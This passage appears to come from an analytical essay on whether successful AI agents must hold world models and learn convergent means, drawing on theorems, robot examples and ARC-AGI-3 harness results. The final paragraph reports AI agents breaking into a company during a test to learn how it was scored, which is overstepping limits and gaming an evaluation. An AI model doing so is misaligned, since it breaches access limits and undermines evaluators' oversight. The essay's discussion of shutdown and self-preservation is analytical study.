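They consider their approach better than theories that simply assume agents have world models, because "competence can be measured". This answers the charge of circularity well if the goals used to measure competence differ from the goal one wants to predict. Suppose a robot has filled a tank, washed a floor and cooled an engine, all of which needed the pump, and the switch was out of position each time. We can then reasonably predict that the robot will reset the switch when someone asks it to empty a flooded cellar. That prediction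 isn't circular, because nobody has yet seen the robot empty a cellar.

This argument applies more strongly to Bostrom's candidates for convergent means than to most steps, because the more widely useful a means is, the harder it is for an agent to pass a broad range of tests without learning about it. If a fraction f of all goals require a certain step, the chance that none of k randomly chosen test goals requires it is (1 − f)^k. With ten test goals, this chance is about 0.1% for a step that half of all goals require, and about 90% for a step that one goal in a hundred requires.

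However, this assumes that the agent has to obtain the means itself during the tests. If a colleague resets the switch before every trial, the robot can complete a thousand pump tasks without learning that the switch matters. Similarly, testers often provide electricity, computing power and money in advance so that they can test something else. An agent's success then depends on these resources but gives no evidence that the agent would know to acquire them.

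The 2025 theorem also leaves out permanent shutdown, because it assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, and an agent that nobody will ever switch on again can't leave the state it is in. The theorem therefore can't show that a competent agent understands what shutdown would do to its goals, an understanding that the argument about self-preservation depends on. The agent might have learned this in another way, for example by reading about computers.

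Defining capability as Bostrom does, as skill in reasoning rather than success, avoids the circularity and makes the premise an empirical claim. But neither theorem is about capability in this sense, and anyone who relies on the premise needs evidence about how skilled reasoners acquire the relevant facts.

### What an agent can get wrong and still pass

An agent can have a high average score and still be ignorant of a single link. If 10 of 1,000 test tasks depend on the switch, a robot that doesn't know about it can fail all 10 and still succeed at 99% of the tasks. Likewise, an average error of 0.01 over 100 transitions can mean 99 perfect estimates and one that is completely wrong. Nayebi accepts a related limit, that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish states that are "never tested by the goals".

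*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds its account around this unevenness. It proves that if an agent falls short of optimal, no fixed limit on its failure rate holds for goals of every depth, at least if its choices are non-random and depend only on its goal and current state. This is plausible because the chance of failure grows with each task in a chain. A robot that completes an errand 95% of the time, when 100% is possible, has less than an even chance of completing 14 in a row.

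They therefore examine one transition at a time, using goals whose best success rate depends only on that transition. If the agent passes these tests, the estimate of its probability has an error of at most

$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P).$$

For the worn pump at depth 9 with δ at 0.1, this is about 0.09, whereas the earlier theorem allows an error of about 0.26. For transitions that fail the tests, Lu and colleagues prove that any model built from the agent's behaviour must differ noticeably from the truth. Their procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it can confirm that an agent has learned a link the testers already know about. It also wouldn't help testers who hadn't thought of the switch.

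Lu and colleagues note that success often depends on a few *bottleneck* steps, such as logging in or submitting the checkout form when shopping online. An agent that regularly completes purchases requiring a login must be getting through the login somehow, but it can be completely wrong about pages it never needs and still buy the right item. Success at a goal is therefore strong evidence about the steps that goal requires and almost no evidence about steps that matter only to other goals.

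An agent can achieve every goal in its present environment without knowing some causal facts about it. Richens and colleagues give the example of two variables that change at the same time, where you usually can't tell from the transition probabilities which causes the other. Suppose a lamp is lit whenever a switch is on. A robot could plan perfectly knowing only that the two always go together. But if an electrician later disconnected the lamp, the robot would need to know that the switch controls the lamp rather than the reverse. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in a familiar one.

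### Taking the step without knowing why

An agent that succeeds must have taken every necessary step, but it may not have taken each one as a means to success. On a dark beach, newly hatched sea turtles reach the sea by crawling towards the brightest part of the horizon, which is usually over the water. Natural selection favoured hatchlings that did this, and a hatchling can do it without representing the sea or any advantage of being in it. Where there are street lamps or hotels behind the beach, hatchlings often crawl inland towards the lights, because they follow brightness even when it doesn't lead to water.

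Trial and error can have the same result within one animal's lifetime. Psychologists test for this by training rats to press a lever for food and then making the food unattractive, for example by pairing it with illness. They then give the rats the lever again but no food, so the rats can't learn anything new from the results of pressing. After brief training, rats typically press much less than before, which suggests they were pressing to get the food. After long training, they often keep pressing. By then the lever itself seems to prompt the action, whether or not the rat still wants the food.

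A simple learning rule would give a robot a habit of this kind. Suppose the robot stores one number for each of two routines, "reset the switch, then press start" and "press start", and always picks the routine with the higher number. After each evening, it moves the number for the routine it used a tenth of the way towards the points it received. After long training, the number is 7 for the first routine and 0 for the second. Nothing in the robot represents that the pump depends on the switch.

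If an electrician then rewires the pump so that it no longer needs the reset, the robot could earn 10 points by going straight to the button. But it still earns 7 with its old routine, so neither number changes and it makes the trip for ever. If the pump instead breaks down for good, each trip brings −3 points. After k evenings the number for the trip is

$$-3 + 10 \times 0.9^{k},$$

which falls below 0 after the twelfth. The robot makes 12 useless trips and loses 36 points before it stops. An informed robot would change its plan on the first evening in both cases, provided someone told it what had happened.

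Selection among many robots can produce the habit even faster. If the robots start with fixed routines and an engineer keeps only those that get their pumps running, all the robots she keeps reset the switch. They are the most capable by her test, but they know no more about the switch than the ones she discarded.

The engineer could tell the surviving robots apart by giving them new goals. If asked to press start while keeping the pump silent, a robot with the fixed routine would reset the switch and fail, whereas an informed robot would leave it alone. The theorem about general agents relies on such varied goals, because no single habit can work for goals that require opposite actions.

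But an agent could have a separate habit for every goal. If it had enough of them, one could calculate the transition probabilities from its policy, even though the agent never did. Richens and colleagues allow for this. They prove that the policy contains a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows. Premise 3 is about belief, so their theorem is not enough to establish it. Belief matters in practice because it affects what the agent does when a needed step stops helping and it has no habit for the new situation.

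Researchers can sometimes look inside an agent for a model of its environment. Richens and Everitt describe work by Li and colleagues on a GPT model trained to predict legal moves in Othello. The network developed an internal representation of the board. When the researchers altered that representation, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for positions unlike any in its training, so the network was using the representation to make its predictions. It had learned the consequences of moves within the game, but the experiment didn't test whether it would look for something that its task required but its training had never revealed.

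### Games without instructions

A more direct test is to put an AI system in an unfamiliar environment without telling it how to succeed. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of games for this purpose. Each game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has at most five keys and an undo action, and can select a cell. Nothing happens between its turns. The system's instructions begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." They also ask for an exact action and explain that the reply will carry over to the next turn, but they don't explain the rules, what the actions do or what counts as winning.

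The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols so that players can't rely on knowledge from other games. They allowed the first level to be easy enough that random play occasionally wins it. Later levels had to remain unsolved after up to a million random moves, and they combine rules the player learned earlier. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means only that some people solved each one.

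The score measures how efficiently a player learns. If a typical good human player completes a level in h actions and the AI system takes a, the system's score for that level is

$$\left(\min\left\{1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right\}\right)^{2},$$

and later levels count for more. A system that needs ten times as many actions as the human gets 1%. In March 2026 the best score was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In a game with five levels, completing only the first level at human speed is worth 1/15 of the total, or 6.7%. A system that did this in one game out of 13 and completed nothing else would therefore score about 0.5%.

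Systems soon improved. The main results are these:

| System | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Official prompt, no specialised software | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard harness | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

A *harness* is the software that connects a model to its task. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% because the two models ran under different conditions. On the Standard harness,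 the rise from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7% is still very large.

Astra's behaviour is better evidence than its score that it discovers how the games work. ARC Prize found that it wrote notes in its own shorthand about objects, rules and planned moves. With a third harness that let it run code, Astra wrote programs to model each game, and in a maze with moving guards it checked its predictions against what it then saw. Under the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. That would be very hard to do by trying things at random, so it must have worked out what its actions did and which ones it needed.

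Frontier systems tend to play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game's rules, and they make no progress before that. ARC Prize had expected them to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game. Agents therefore struggle in these games mostly because they lack the link, as the falsely certain robot did, and not because they plan badly once they have it. An earlier experiment in *ARC-AGI-3* supports this. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one game by itself and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had built after studying a few of the public games. On another game, it still scored 0% with the same harness. People had supplied a strategy that suited the first game but not the second.

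The difference between the harnesses also shows that an agent can discover a link and then lose it. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% when it had to decide what to write down and 98.6% when the software preserved its reasoning. With reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7% with the second harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect seen earlier with GPT-5.6 Sol. The two settings retain the model's reasoning and condense its history. With them, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. Low scores from earlier in the year may therefore partly reflect forgetting.

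An agent can sometimes succeed in a game without understanding it. Liew (2026) claims in *Explore Before You Solve* that simple strategies can reach a solution in all 25 public games, in some cases by repeating one action up to 200 times. Success on those games is therefore poor evidence of understanding. This criticism doesn't apply directly to Astra's scores, which come from a separate set of 55 harder games that ARC Prize keeps from the public. Liew also built an agent that explores, checks what it has found and only then plans. With a very small language model, it solved 4 of the 25 public games, while versions that acted at random or skipped the exploration scored zero. This suggests that exploration helps a weak model.

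The most important limit of this evidence on unknown necessary steps is that the system learns from the prompt that it is playing a game. Since it has received no rules, it also knows that there are rules to discover. This makes it like the robot with the torn manual, not the robot that has never suspected a missing step. It also doesn't need to discover which actions are available, since it chooses from a short list of controls, though one of them can select any of 4,096 cells. ARC Prize adds that the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike much of the real world.

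Outside games, METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face during a test seemed mainly driven to learn how the test was scored. Testing an agent in the unaware robot's position would require giving it instructions that look complete but leave out a necessary step, then seeing whether it looks for the step *before* anything goes wrong.
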